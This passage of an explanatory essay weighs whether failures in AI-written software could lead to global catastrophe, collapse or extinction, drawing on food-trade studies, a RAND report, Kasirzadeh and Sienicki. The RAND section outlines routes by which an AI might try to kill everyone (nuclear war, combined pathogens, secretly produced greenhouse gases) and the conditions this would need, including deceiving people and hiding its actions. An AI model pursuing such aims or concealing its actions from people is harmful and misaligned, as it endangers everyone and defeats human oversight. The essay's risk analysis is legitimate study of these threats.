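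Wealth and technology help a society prevent a breakdown, but simple technology makes life after one easier. Connected societies can get help from their neighbours, while isolated ones are better protected from trouble elsewhere. Jehn and colleagues judge that Australia and New Zealand best balance these factors if they can keep trading, and also name Switzerland and Uruguay. They include Cuba because it has coped with little trade and shortages of fuel and fertilizer. They present these countries as illustrations, chosen partly by how often each came up in the documents they reviewed and partly from their own inferences.

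Cities would fare worst, because they depend on constant deliveries. Poor countries are also at risk, even where their own farms are untouched. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most countries would lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports after an infrastructure loss, because harvests would fall in the countries that export. Governments could make this worse by banning exports for fear of being unable to buy food later.

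Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that countries agree in advance not to ban exports, spread trade among more suppliers, keep backup communications and write a food plan for each kind of disaster, as researchers have done for Argentina in a nuclear winter. Larger food stocks would help, but buying them would raise prices for people who are already hungry. The researchers also see a role for farming that needs fewer chemicals. An expert quoted in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* disagreed, saying that "organic agriculture is not the solution" and that farmers need an economy that rewards adapting to local conditions. For a software failure, the agreements, plans and communications would be the most useful of these, because farms might never run out of chemicals.

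### What extinction would take

Critics of existential warnings can accept all of this and still say that software failures are less severe than an existential catastrophe. Outages so far have been local or brief, engineers have reversed them, and nearly everyone has survived, while extinction is much harder to cause.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND Corporation report, examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried to do so through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any such plan to work.

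Nuclear war did not meet the standard of extinction, since some people would most likely survive even if every warhead exploded. Disease came closer. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone if something also reached the communities that had isolated themselves. The third route was secretly making a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases.

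Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do in any of these scenarios: aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed. He writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". A faulty payments program has no aim, persuades nobody, and would stop running when the power failed. The study is therefore strong evidence against extinction from AI-generated software.

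The RAND study barely covers disasters short of human extinction because the team deliberately left them out. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough" for their purposes. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team thought AI could still do considerable damage with enough access and authority.

People who quote odds of disaster often blur this distinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use p(doom), shorthand for a guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. It adds that there is no scientific way to calculate the odds.

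The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe in the extinction part. He meant that AI, like the other two, was a risk "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He was particularly concerned about machines that act on the physical world and are open to class breaks, in which one flaw defeats every system of the same type. Condition 3 describes an accidental form of the same weakness.

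### Recovery from collapse

A collapse of civilization would be worse than a bad outage but short of extinction, and people might or might not recover from it. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the mid-1300s. The population took well over a century to recover, but farming, towns and governments continued. In a 2020 analysis, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez judged that even a disaster that killed 90 percent of people and ruined much of the world's infrastructure would be very unlikely to lead directly to extinction.

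Whether the survivors would regain an industrial civilization is less certain. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they probably would, since they would have libraries, tools and crops that took earlier people thousands of years to develop. But he worried that previous generations have already burned much of the easily reached coal and oil.

A collapse caused by software would leave survivors better placed than one caused by war, because roads, factories, power stations, fields and most engineers would remain. But some knowledge might be lost with the computers that store it. Production can also fall by much more than the share of capacity lost. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where destroying about 30 percent of industrial capacity cut production by around 80 percent because factories depend on one another's parts.

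Software is easier to restore than a bombed factory because people can copy it. Once power and machines are available, people can use one working installation or good backup to restore thousands of others within days. If the code itself were at fault, programmers could replace it with something simpler that did only the essential jobs. An electricity company can't quickly rebuild all its software, but it might manage a basic program that shows which lines are live. The loss would be permanent only if people had also lost the ability to write simple programs, and the evidence on comprehension debt doesn't come close to showing that.

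### Many smaller failures

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges the idea that a disaster of this size has to happen all at once. She calls the usual picture, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, decisive. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually classed as social or ethical problems, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

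Software failures could add up in a similar way if they used up money, spare staff and public trust faster than people restored them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country starts with 100 units of such reserves, loses 10 in each serious outage, and regains two a month up to the original 100. If an outage comes every six months, the country recovers fully each time. If one comes every four months, it falls two units further behind each time, and after 15 years nothing is left. A modest rise in frequency, with no change in severity, causes this decline, which would be easy to miss for most of those 15 years.

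This is a more plausible route from AI-written code to lasting harm than Smith's sudden stop, because more code is likely to mean more failures even if each line is no worse. The example leaves out that outages can build reserves as well as use them up. The 2003 blackout and the Rogers outage both led to stronger safeguards. But companies also forget, or fail to learn from one another, as CrowdStrike did when it repeated Symantec's mistake. Nobody has measured whether any country's reserves are rising or falling overall.

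Another reply to the existential objection is that a catastrophe can deserve attention without threatening the species. The United Nations estimates that 673 million people went hungry in 2024. If a long failure in payments or shipping raised food prices and 1.5 percent of them starved to death, the roughly ten million deaths would meet the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, even if no rich country ran out of food. Jehn and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the deaths of at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. No plausible outage would kill nearly that many unless farming collapsed or a nuclear war broke out.

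### Evidence for a step and evidence for a path

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. Its main warning is that evidence for one step on a path to any of these outcomes does not support the other steps. For example, a study may show that linked networks can fail together without showing that a particular country's networks are linked in that way, that its safeguards would fail, or that its people could not rebuild.

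Showing that a loss is permanent takes more evidence than showing that it is long. If a city still has no reliable power after five years, the failure has been long, but anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why nobody could ever restore the power. For disasters that pass through a catastrophe, the chance of a permanent outcome is p × (1 − Q), where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once it has happened. If p were 1 in 100 and Q were 95 percent, both made-up numbers for illustration, the chance would be 1 in 2,000.

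A second term in the equation covers permanent outcomes that involve no catastrophe. People might hand so many decisions to automated systems that they lose the knowledge and the alternatives they would need to take those decisions back. Code that nobody has read could contribute to this. A government might keep the legal right to replace the software behind its pensions or its power grid but never dare to, because nobody could predict what would break. Sienicki and Sienicki think that people need a practical way to change the arrangement in order to remain in charge, but do not need to understand every component. Banks are now replacing 50-year-old COBOL programs, which shows that such dependence can last for decades and still be reversible.

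They recommend measuring smaller quantities, such as how often people detect a given fault in time and how often a service recovers from it. But they warn that recovery rates from local incidents can't be assumed to apply to a worldwide one. When TSB's systems failed, its customers could open accounts elsewhere, and New York restarted its grid with help from Quebec, but a worldwide failure would leave no unaffected neighbour to help.
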